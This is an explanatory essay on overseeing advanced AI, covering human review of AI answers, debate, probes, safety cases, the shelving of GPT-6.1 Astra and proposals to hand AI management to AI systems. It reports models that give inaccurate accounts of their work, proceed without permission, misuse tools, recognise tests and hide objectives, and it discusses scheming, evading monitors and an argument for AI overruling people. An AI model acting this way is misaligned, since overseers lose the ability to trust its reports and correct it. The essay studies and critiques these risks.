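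Showing several answers didn't prevent this. On questions about possible lies by AI models, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11 per cent of the people who picked a suggestion picked the right one. Dividing questions into smaller ones often left people with nothing to do except review. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions.

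These results come from paid online workers, and Shi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the help caused the differences. On two of the eight question sets, the assistants couldn't search the web, but the models they were compared with could. Experts with better tools might do better. But AI help can improve people's average score while making them worse at oversight, so anyone who tests a review tool should report how many of the AI's errors people catch with it.

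Combining people's answers with the AI's afterwards was no easier. Choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored 78 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone. In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained 0.4 points this way, scoring 69.3 per cent against 68.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions in that study, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them.

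Reviewers might do better if they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict, or if they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The first change led to better use of AI in one earlier fact-checking study. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both, especially on wrong answers that the AI states confidently.

Reviewers also have to decide when to check. Li and colleagues consider a 100-step task in which a system is at least 95 per cent likely to get each step right. After 13 steps, the chance that it has made no mistakes could be as low as about 51 per cent. If someone checks after every 13 steps and corrects 99 per cent of the errors, the chance that at least one check misses an error is at most 3.8 per cent. A single check at the end would reduce that to 1 per cent, but would come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Both figures assume a reviewer who corrects 99 per cent of errors,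 and nobody has shown that people can do this with superhuman work.

### Debate and internal states

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If one system claims that a power line can carry twice its normal load, the other can point to a sensor reading that shows otherwise, and the engineer judging the debate only has to check that reading.

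In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about texts they couldn't read in full. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues reported that human judges without access to the text were right 88 per cent of the time after a longer debate, compared with 60 per cent without help.

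That is a large gain, but the questions had known answers and the debaters could support their claims with quotations. A judge can check less in a debate about how to reorganise an economy. Xu and colleagues noted in 2026 that evidence for such methods was still limited. Debaters may also share blind spots, as Sonnet and Gemini often did, and then neither will expose the other's mistake.

Reading a model's internal states could provide information that its behaviour doesn't. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. However, each successful team found important evidence by searching the training data, so their success can't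 be credited to reading internal states alone. The teams also knew that there was something to find.

Shi and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to predict from the internal activity of the Qwen 3.5 9B model whether its answers were correct. They hoped to use these predictions to choose between the model's answers and people's, but no version consistently beat using the better source alone. If developers trained models to produce reassuring readings, Goodhart's law would be a problem here too.

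### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough by itself, so developers need a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case starts with a specific claim. A power company might claim that an AI system that schedules power stations overnight will not cause a major blackout in the next year. The company could divide this into smaller claims, for example that the system can't control the daytime supply, that engineers will notice a dangerous schedule, and that they can replace it before morning. Each claim needs evidence, such as tests of the access controls or timed drills. The company should also list what could prove each claim wrong, such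 as a software update that gives the system new powers.

This makes it easier to see which evidence matters most. It also limits the conclusion to one use, so a case for overnight scheduling doesn't support letting the system run the whole grid.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. Its argument about misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of catastrophe.

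The claim about unnoticed misalignment is especially important because Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that claim is false. Anthropic supports the claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It rates unnoticed misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each kind of evidence alone, but "very unlikely" overall.

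Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the lines of evidence fail for different reasons. Suppose hidden misalignment would escape each of two checks 20 per cent of the time. It would escape both 4 per cent of the time if the checks were independent, but up to 20 per cent if they shared a weakness. Tests of current models and experience with earlier ones may share a weakness, because if models can hide misalignment by recognising tests, the earlier models could have looked safe for the same reason. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The assessment also includes a review by Claude, which may find errors that people missed but is a poor independent check on whether Claude is hiding something.

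Even a sound safety case offers little protection if the person who relies on it doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing a good case once showed that its writers understood the system. Now developers work under time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent case that no human understands.

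They propose two additions. The first is a written account of why the understanding behind the decision is good enough. It should show that the argument is coherent, rests on facts and fits what other sources say, and that its simplifications are true enough for the decision. One such simplification is the assumption that two checkers' errors are independent. It is harmless if the errors rarely coincide, but if one checker misses everything the other misses, it could make the danger look five times smaller than it is.

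The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker. She has to show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. She must do the same for the system in its setting, for the decision, and for how the choice was framed. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters. For instance, a manager at the power company might have to predict what would happen if the sensors failed during a storm.

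Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The analysis led them to change the safety case by dropping a claim about oversight borrowed from an existing case and considering what would happen if the company discovered sabotage after shipping the robots. They also applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against building superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for decision-makers but haven't yet tried them on any, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish understanding from a well-rehearsed answer.

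The proposal is most demanding for superhuman systems. If the safety argument depends on reasoning that no person can follow, no honest decision-maker could complete the statement. Barrett and colleagues suggest that discovering this could be useful, because the decision-maker would then know that she lacked a basis for approval.

### Two decisions in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the company's August report for the reasons. That report deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, so the rating depends partly on how similar Opus 5.5 is to them. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in the same report. The company had become less certain after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, according to its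 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best score so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. In the audit, Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it was given or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but said the audit still had limits. One is its size, because even 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure would only show a failure rate below about one in 1,000. Another is that the model appeared to recognise it was being tested in 36 per cent of transcripts. In separate tests of AI agents without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

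Outsiders checked only part of this. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks to study its effect on AI research. METR stated that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. It did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Anthropic also named Frontier Design as an outside evaluator. But in the summary of its system card, Anthropic cites outside testing only to support its conclusions about AI research, and relies on its own report for misalignment.

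Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In OpenAI's tests, Astra had shown more deceptive behaviour than the previous model, including giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

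The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI was struggling to balance this persistence with staying within the user's limits. A system that works around obstacles is more useful, but it may also work around a missing permission.

OpenAI's decision also rested on its own tests, and the press accounts name no outside evaluator of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint mentions tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but those were done on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how badly the new model performed or what standard OpenAI applied.

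Even so, OpenAI needed less evidence to withhold its model than Anthropic needed to call the risk low. A few clear failures can show that a model isn't ready, even if it recognised the tests. Anthropic had to infer that serious failures were rare from not finding them, and small samples, shared blind spots and recognition of tests weaken this kind of inference most. Its conclusion may still be right, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

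OpenAI plans to find out what went wrong and continue refining the model. If it keeps making new versions until one passes the same tests, a pass will be weaker evidence of safety. Suppose every version is unsafe but has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. After 20 independent attempts, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one has passed. Passing new tests that OpenAI hasn't used to choose or train the model would be much better evidence that it had fixed the problem.

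## Could people hand over the management of AI itself?

At OpenAI, people still have to find out what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, design new tests and decide when a later version is ready. AI systems could do more and more of that work. If they did nearly all of it, and also set the company's strategy and designed their own successors, OpenAI would have made a handoff. A government or humanity as a whole could also make one.

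### Trust and decisions

People can hand over trust, decisions, or both. They hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them terrible harm if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when the systems choose and nobody really reviews the choice. If an AI system operates all the switches on a power grid but follows a plan engineers wrote, they have handed over a great deal of trust but few decisions. If the system only decides which pylons to repaint first, they have handed over a decision and almost no trust.

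A trustworthy system may still be the wrong one to make decisions. A charity might have a chief executive who never lies and obeys every order, but who likes risk much more than its board does. The board could safely give her the bank passwords and still regret letting her set the strategy.

People can also lose control of decisions that are formally still theirs. In one scenario, AI systems negotiate a treaty that a human committee has the power to reject. Whenever members objected in the past, the systems patiently explained why they were wrong, so the committee has stopped objecting. Volume can have the same effect. Suppose AI agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of work. A researcher with the formal power to approve them would need 167 hours to review a single day's output, even if she spent only one minute on each task.

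Some critics find the idea of handing over trust too vague. The employees of almost any company could wreck it if they all acted together, yet nobody would say its shareholders had made a handoff. This is a good objection because it shows that shareholders are protected by employees' different interests and the difficulty of coordinating. It may therefore be more useful to ask how many independent people or systems would have to fail at once for something terrible to happen than whether a handoff has taken place.

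Some forecasters expect developers to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. For a time, AI systems might then be able to take over the world but not be allowed to fix problems they understand much better than people do.

### Why anyone would do it

Suppose a research project would take people 100 weeks, including ten weeks of checking. If AI does everything except the checking and works 50 times faster than people, the project takes 11.8 weeks. An AI that worked 500 times faster than people would save only about another week and a half. Letting the slower AI do the checking as well would cut the total to two weeks. As AI gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the project's time.

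That delay could be dangerous if a reckless rival were about to build something worse, or if terrorists were using AI to design weapons. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that avoiding a handoff will become increasingly impractical for reasons like these. But it also says that a rushed handoff would be very risky and that gaining more time would be much better. It recommends a rushed handoff only if there is no way to get more time, but doesn't defend this claim.

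### Replacing the safety researchers

One proposal is to start by replacing human AI safety researchers with AI agents. The agents would have to be more capable and more trustworthy than the researchers they replace, rather than safe in an absolute sense. Human researchers can leak secrets, tamper with training data or make mistakes, so removing them could sometimes improve safety. The agents could then build a safe superintelligence themselves, build a better system to take over from them, or first advise on whether people should trust them with either job.

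Developers could test an AI's ability much as employers test applicants, with interviews and trial work. For longer tasks, they could train a model without any AI research from 2024 and 2025, then see whether it rediscovers the main results faster than people did.

Trustworthiness is harder to establish. The proposal offers four arguments for it, which developers could combine.

| Argument for trusting the agents | What developers would have to show |
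|---|---|
| They are roughly aligned and will stay so until the job is done | They behave at least as safely as people on similar tasks and are not pretending |
| They can't defeat the checks that they run on one another | Testers who try to sabotage a long practice project fail |
| More research by people would not change the conclusion | Reviewers find errors that testers have planted in the agents' research |
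| They have reasons to behave, as human staff do | They believe the promised rewards, respond to them as people do and don't share the same goals |

The first argument rests on the idea that good behaviour rarely vanishes when a task changes only a little, unless someone has tampered with the system or the system was faking it. If that is right, the agents could test one another on gradually harder tasks and correct problems as they appeared. This works only if the agents go wrong in different ways. A persuasive but harmful idea could spread through thousands of identical copies, whereas a human reviewer might have noticed and stopped it.

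The second argument is meant to hold even if the agents are not aligned at all. Overthrowing a dictator takes coordination, which is why Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for years after most Romanians, including much of the army, had come to hate him. Developers can watch AI agents more closely than any dictator watches his subjects, since they can record every word, but copies of one model can predict each other's behaviour far better than Romanian officers could. To test their checks on the agents, developers might have the agents redo three years of string theory from data that ends in 2021, while testers try to make them sabotage the work. That could be extremely expensive, and a cheaper alternative is for the agents to keep testing the checks on themselves, with each test showing that the next one will be reliable.

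In the third argument, AI agents supervised by humans would do the equivalent of several years' research on whether to hand over the management of AI. People couldn't read it all, so they would sample it by picking an objection and checking the records to see whether the agents had considered it. Testers can plant errors to measure how many this process catches, but they can only plant the kinds of errors they can think of.

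The fourth argument relies on incentives such as a share in the company's profits or payments for reporting another agent's misbehaviour. It gives the least assurance, because nobody knows whether a misaligned system would want these rewards.

One critic asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI that can. He imagined a foundation that is wrong about when powerful AI will arrive, whose judges give prizes to whoever tells them not to worry, and which trains an AI on its own judgements. Nothing in that training would teach the AI to tell the foundation that it was wrong.

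The proposal's defender replied that the training should teach AI how people improve their views, not just what they currently think. A system that faithfully imitated a good researcher for three months could help create one that did so for six months, then a year, and eventually decades. Each step would be small enough to check. But another critic pointed out that some work can't be divided this way because each thought depends on the one before, so ten people with three months each can't always do what one person does in six. A third critic asked what developers would do when they caught a system planning to deceive them, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide its plans better. The defender agreed that this was the main problem and thought careful experiments could make progress on it.

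### What the first AI managers would need

Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers have already prevented scheming, in which a system hides its real goals and behaves well until it can gain power. It acknowledges that this assumption leaves out a large part of the difficulty, but the remaining problems are still hard.

The first AI managers would have to work faithfully for people on enormous, vague tasks whose results nobody could easily check, such as working out how to handle the risks from AI. They would have to accept correction and shutdown from a designated group of people, who would still make the long-term choices about values, such as how Earth should be governed. They would also need wisdom, meaning good judgement even where feedback is poor or absent. A system could be excellent at programming and still fail to foresee that an experiment was too dangerous to run.

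Redwood Research suggests aiming for AI systems whose judgement matches that of the best human experts. These experts disagree a great deal, but Redwood thinks the judgement of either Rohin Shah or Nate Soares, for example, would probably be good enough. Experiments could settle some disputes, and AI systems could pursue several approaches at once. Poor judgement within this range might make the work five times slower without ruining it. That seems plausible for research that people can repeat after a failure, but less so for an irreversible choice, such as whether to train a much more powerful system, where imitating the wrong expert could be fatal.

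The systems would have to keep up this standard through many years' worth of work. Redwood Research imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies working perhaps 50 times faster than people, so each would do almost 17 years of work in four months. The copies might become deluded or form echo chambers, and people might be too slow or know too little to notice.

Redwood Research advises handing the management of AI to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. A stronger system would work faster, but the people preparing the handoff would probably need months anyway, so the extra speed would save little time. Redwood also worries that developers will use safety as an excuse to keep building stronger systems, while putting off plans for a handoff because the idea sounds frightening.

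People may not be able to hand over the management of AI to a system of modest ability. If the job requires learning from as few examples as a human expert needs, a system that learns that efficiently might study far more than any person and soon become vastly superhuman. Redwood Research guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but isn't confident.

### Testing work that nobody can check

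Developers could start by testing AI systems in fields where people already know the answers, such as parts of physics, and keep those answers out of the training data. They could also use unpublished research. MIRI, for example, has some that may resemble the hardest tasks AI managers would face, and developers could see whether a system reproduces it or does better.

Developers could also test a system on forecasting. They would avoid training it to forecast, then give it huge resources and ask for the most accurate forecasts it can produce. A system that was really trying might train a copy of itself to forecast well. People can score the forecasts later, even if they could not have made them.

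In the most relevant test, developers would train some versions of a system with careful supervision and others with worse supervision or only short tasks, then have better judges examine them all. If behaviour gets much worse as supervision gets worse, developers would have little reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that people can't supervise at all. If behaviour hardly changes, they would have more reason for hope, but they would still have to extrapolate to work far beyond anything they had tested.

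They could also run a trial lasting a fifth as long as the planned handoff. But people might need years to check the results, and the trial could not include the most dangerous actions, such as building a more powerful AI. Redwood Research thinks tests like these would help developers improve their systems but not give a high level of assurance. It expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

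Current AI systems appear to be far from able to manage AI, since METR found that they still need people's help with the most important parts of training. Those parts are probably easier to check than strategy, because a developer can measure whether a new training method works. AI companies will have strong commercial reasons to make their systems better at such tasks, so good results there may be little evidence of good open-ended judgement.

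### Better or worse with each generation

The first AI managers do not have to be perfect if they improve the systems that follow. Redwood Research hopes that a good enough first generation would make its successors wiser and more aligned as well as more capable, and calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". If the successors were only more capable, the same flaws would do more harm and be harder to find.

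A simple model shows what has to go right. Suppose each generation passes on a share k of its own error after correcting what it can, and adds an amount s of new error. If e is the error in one generation, the error in the next is

k · e + s.

If k is less than 1, the error levels off at s / (1 − k). When s is 1, that limit is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, with the same s, the error keeps growing. Starting from zero, it reaches about 16 after ten generations and 164 after thirty.

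These cases would look similar at first. After three generations, the error is 2.7 if k is 0.9 and 3.3 if k is 1.1. Developers who saw either figure might reasonably conclude that all was well, although the error eventually levels off in the first case and grows without limit in the second.

Errors could grow because each generation judges the next by its own standards. A system with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may reward its successor for sharing that idea, and so reinforce it. The share k could also rise as the error grows, because a system with a small flaw might want people to fix it, while one with a larger flaw might no longer see it as a flaw. Small errors would then shrink over the generations, but large enough ones would not.

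Correcting errors also takes time. If each increase in ability takes a month of AI research and keeping the new system safe takes another month, a careful developer needs twice as long as a careless one. If safety takes ten times as much work as ability, the careful developer needs eleven months for each increase. Redwood Research expects the extra work to become small eventually but thinks it could be substantial before then. AI managers might gain time by negotiating with rivals, perhaps more successfully than people could.

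Redwood Research puts the chance of success above 90 per cent if developers have a good start and a lead of perhaps a month, though it adds a question mark to the figure. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but less sure how hard it is to reach. Even if the estimate is correct, developers who had already got the hardest parts right could still face almost a one in ten chance of failure.

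### The case for rule by AI

Under that plan, people would still make the most important choices about values. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI should eventually make most of those choices too. The author, a utilitarian who writes under a pseudonym, wants to hand them only to systems that care about moral arguments and change their values in response to good ones. There should first be strong evidence that these systems are aligned, have stable preferences and are better at philosophy than the best people. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

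The main argument for letting AI manage AI is that such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Nearly every past society committed moral outrages that its members thought normal, so ours probably does too. Advice from AI might not stop us. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up, and expects them to ignore an AI that told them to care about wild animals or conscious computer programs. Letting people overrule a wiser AI would make its decisions worse, just as a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make his play worse.

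Whether a handoff is worth trying depends heavily on how bad the future would be if people stayed in charge. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future not guided by moral principles would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On those guesses, if a failed handoff were worth nothing, trying for the compromise would make sense even with a 10 per cent chance of success. But if the unguided future were half as good as the compromise, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. A failed handoff could also be worse than nothing, and people can often wait for better odds.

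Anyone can see that Carlsen wins, even without understanding his moves, but ethics has no such result to check. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, where the essay appeared, posted an AI-written critique arguing that if philosophers can't agree on the answers, they can't write a test to confirm that an AI has found them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers on whether AI is better at philosophy than they are. That could show that AI argues well, but people can argue brilliantly for terrible conclusions.

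Another reader saw a tension in the plan, which requires AI to be aligned with human values before the handoff but also expects it to discover that some of those values are wrong. If a system then acted on its discovery against people's wishes, they might reasonably call it misaligned. Bentham's Bulldog replies in the essay that if people knew they would want something after ideal reflection, they would already have a reason to pursue it. Even if that is true, people would have to trust the system to tell them what they would want.

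### Who would control the rulers?

Several readers worried more about the AI's owners than about its philosophy. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI's mind in a way nobody can rewrite a person's. One reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that these owners could build virtuous systems to encourage a handoff and then change them. If AI systems had votes, powerful people could also create millions of them to vote for what those people want. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems under such control would not be virtuous and so would not meet the conditions for a handoff. This answer covers systems that are corrupt from the start, but a system can meet every condition at the handoff and still be corrupted by whoever later gets access to its training.

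The essay proposes safeguards, such as an international project to build the AI, or a rule that systems from several companies must agree before acting. Agreement would be reassuring only if the systems had different weaknesses, but Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini often made the same mistakes in the tests of human and AI checkers.

People would also lose most of their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives and that countries don't let children vote, but voters can remove their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that there could be far more conscious digital minds than people, so denying them power would exclude even more beings. That may be a reason to give some digital minds rights, if they turn out to be conscious, but it doesn't show that they would govern well. As a compromise, Bentham's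 Bulldog suggests that people might keep control of the solar system while AI managed the rest of the universe.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a much more limited arrangement, in which a superintelligent system has authority over one area, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and decide regularly whether to renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, but still finds serious problems with its legitimacy, its resilience, its power over people and the limits on its authority.

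Legitimacy is a problem because citizens should be able to assess the reasons for decisions that bind them. Better tools might reveal how an AI reasons, but they won't help if no human can follow the reasoning. Knowing best also doesn't give anyone the right to rule, just as a doctor can be right about an operation and still have no right to force it on a patient. Power is a problem because even a kind ruler dominates people who can't effectively resist. If they can't resist because the AI is far more capable than they are, changing the institution's rules may not end the domination.

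Rost points out that several protections would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but politicians can still question its leaders, judge whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. All these checks depend on someone outside the bank being able to evaluate its work. If nobody could evaluate a superintelligence, its explanations, its answers to questions and the threat of dismissal would all stop working as checks.

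One objection is that these standards come from theories about people governing people, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost accepts that the theories may need to change. A supporter of rule by AI could say that only the quality of decisions matters, but people would need an independent way to judge that quality, which raises the same problem. The conclusion is weaker if a superintelligence could explain itself in terms people could check, but Rost thinks this is unlikely because its advantage would come from reasoning people can't do.

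Alexandr Wang appealed to a similar idea when he rejected a handover in November 2026. According to Common Dreams, he wants AI to give all people "greater agency and empowerment" and thinks the industry would have to change course to achieve this. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. The omission matters because a company can reject a handover in principle and still drift into one if it keeps building systems whose work its staff can't review.

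### Keeping a handoff partial and reversible

A partial handoff would let AI manage some work while people kept the rest. Redwood Research suggests that if AI were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making strategic decisions until later systems were good enough. People could also keep the power to approve any more powerful successor, since that choice is the hardest to reverse. They could give AI managers a deliberately limited job, such as getting the world through an immediate danger without greatly changing society or the AIs themselves, after which the AIs would return control.

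Limited responsibilities tend to expand. Rost describes how legislatures might give a successful AI one new area after another, each for a good reason. The AI might also exceed its authority in an emergency and receive approval afterwards, or take on a neighbouring problem because the boundary of its role was unclear. Fixed constitutional limits, emergency rules agreed in advance and an independent body to settle boundary disputes could each help. That body would need the power to make binding decisions. Under European Union rules, national parliaments can object that a proposed law covers a matter that should be left to member states, but the European Commission only has to reconsider the proposal. When twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on collective action in 2012, the Commission withdrew it but cited a lack of political support as the reason.

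The AI's authority could expire unless people renewed it, so doing nothing would end the handoff. Ancient Rome limited its emergency dictators to six months. One of them, Cincinnatus, resolved a military crisis in 16 days and resigned, but he lived among people who expected him to step down and could make trouble if he didn't. AI managers would also differ from Cincinnatus in speed. If they worked 50 times faster than people, they would do 25 years' work in six months and about a year's work in a week, so it might be better to limit how much they do than how long they serve.

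Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal process for people to take back control, but a law can't force a far more powerful system to obey. People would need systems that accept correction and staff who still had the skills to take over. Staff who only review AI proposals could go on sounding competent long after losing those skills. The better the AI managers did, the more wasteful it would seem to pay people to practise work nobody needed from them. A company could still have a human team plan and run part of its safety research from start to finish, and regularly rehearse working without the AI managers.

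Such rehearsals would show whether people could still do the work at all. Redwood Research argues that if AI were clearly better than people at managing AI and there were no other way to slow down, stopping a handoff could be worse than letting AI try to repair it. People might therefore be afraid to use the off switch even if it worked perfectly.

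## Who may take the risk, and can anyone afford to wait?

People can become afraid to stop developing AI long before anyone hands power to it. A developer that would prefer to wait may build anyway because it expects a rival to build first. Governments reason the same way about other countries. This reasoning can be correct about each one's interests and still lead them all to a result that none of them wants.

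### If we don't build it, others will

Suppose two developers can each wait until a system is safer or race to build it now. If both wait, humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving. If only one races, the chance is 90 per cent, and if both race, it is 80 per cent. If humanity survives, a developer that raced alone gets benefits worth 100 and the other gets 20. If both waited or both raced, each gets 60. If humanity dies out, both get nothing. The table shows each developer's expected benefit.

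| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 | 0.90 × 20 = 18 |
| Race | 0.90 × 100 = 90 | 0.80 × 60 = 48 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and each gets 48, although each would have got 58.8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers may race even if they know that racing is dangerous. If its rival waits, a developer that counts only its own benefits expects to gain by racing as long as humanity's chance of surviving a lone racer is above 58.8 per cent. It could therefore believe that its project had a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone and still expect to gain.

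Sharing the benefits can change this. Suppose the winner gets 65 and the loser 55. Waiting is then better than racing whether the rival waits (58.8 against 58.5) or races (49.5 against 48). But the shares have to be nearly equal. If a lone racer gets 60 + d and the loser gets 60 − d, racing is worth 0.9 · (60 + d), which is less than 58.8 only if d is below about 5.3. The winner can therefore get at most about 10.7 more than the loser, compared with 80 more in the first version. Investors paying for a chance to dominate the market would find that hard to accept.

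A penalty could also deter racing. A developer gains 31.2 by racing if its rival waits and 30 if its rival races, so the penalty would have to exceed 31.2. If inspectors caught only half of all racers, it would have to exceed 62.4.

In this example, a developer that joins a rival's race doubles the risk of extinction from 10 to 20 per cent, so its choice makes a difference even if others will build the system anyway.

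### What the example leaves out

The example omits whether each developer can verify what the other is doing. With these numbers, verification alone would not help, because racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to wait. Verification matters more when racing is more dangerous. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 50 per cent if one developer races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing against a rival that waits is then worth only 50, so waiting is better. Against a rival that races, waiting is worth 10 and racing 24, so racing is better. Each developer should therefore wait only if it is at least 61 per cent confident that the other will. Two developers that both want to wait might still race if neither can verify that the other is waiting.

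Chips are the most obvious thing to check, since training a leading model takes huge numbers of them. Hindustan Times describes a proposal to sell every AI training chip with a second system attached that monitors its use. This would take time to introduce and would give people a reason to hide chips. In a discouraging recent case, American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. The Commerce Department restricted exports to the company only in November 2026, after a newspaper had made the case public (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Counting chips inside a rival country would presumably be harder.

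Real races also have more than two participants, who may disagree about the danger. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to launch, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one launches is 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the optimizer's curse, because the outcome depends on the most mistaken estimate. If at least six of the ten had to agree to a launch, the chance of a wrong launch would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because the developers' errors would not be independent.

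The example also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting, and it includes only the two developers' potential gains, even though everyone else faces the same risk of extinction.

### Who has agreed?

Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, has put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI companies' plans to Russian roulette in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Unlike people who play Russian roulette, the public has not chosen to take this risk.

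We impose small risks on one another without asking. Anyone who drives a car endangers pedestrians, but pedestrians also benefit from roads and can vote for lower speed limits. Most people have no vote over the companies building AI. About 4 per cent of the world's population lives in the United States, and about a fifth lives in the United States or China. If both countries held referendums and approved a launch, about four-fifths of humanity would still have no say.

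People who would be harmed by delay have no vote either. If Congress paused AI development, a woman in Nigeria might die of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured. Bostrom counts such deaths in his argument about the harm of delay. She hasn't agreed to wait, just as her neighbours haven't agreed to the risk of extinction. Since either choice affects people who never agreed to it, the lack of consent can't settle the question alone.

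Launching an AI reasoner more powerful than humans exposes healthy people to a danger they would not otherwise face, while a pause withholds a benefit that nobody yet knows how to provide safely. Voters who regret a pause can also elect people who will end it.

This supports Häggström's view that developers should have to show that a system is safe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt took the same position in the magazine Nautilus around 2023. They also argued that controlling a self-improving superintelligence is impossible, because people would have to predict its choices and only an equally intelligent mind could do that. This second argument is weaker, because an amateur who can't predict KataGo's moves can still predict that it will win, and a safety case needs predictions of this broader kind. The attacks using rings of stones show that such predictions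 can fail, but not that they always will. Yampolskiy and Hunt also consider probable safety unacceptable when the stakes are this high, but no technology is certain to be safe, and neither is a decision to wait.

### Public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

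Together, the two conditions mean that no one could launch a system unless experts agreed it was safe and the public supported it. But the statement leaves open who would judge whether the conditions hold, how many scientists make a consensus, and which country's public has to agree. If scientists never agreed, the ban would never end, and the delay would leave some people worse off.

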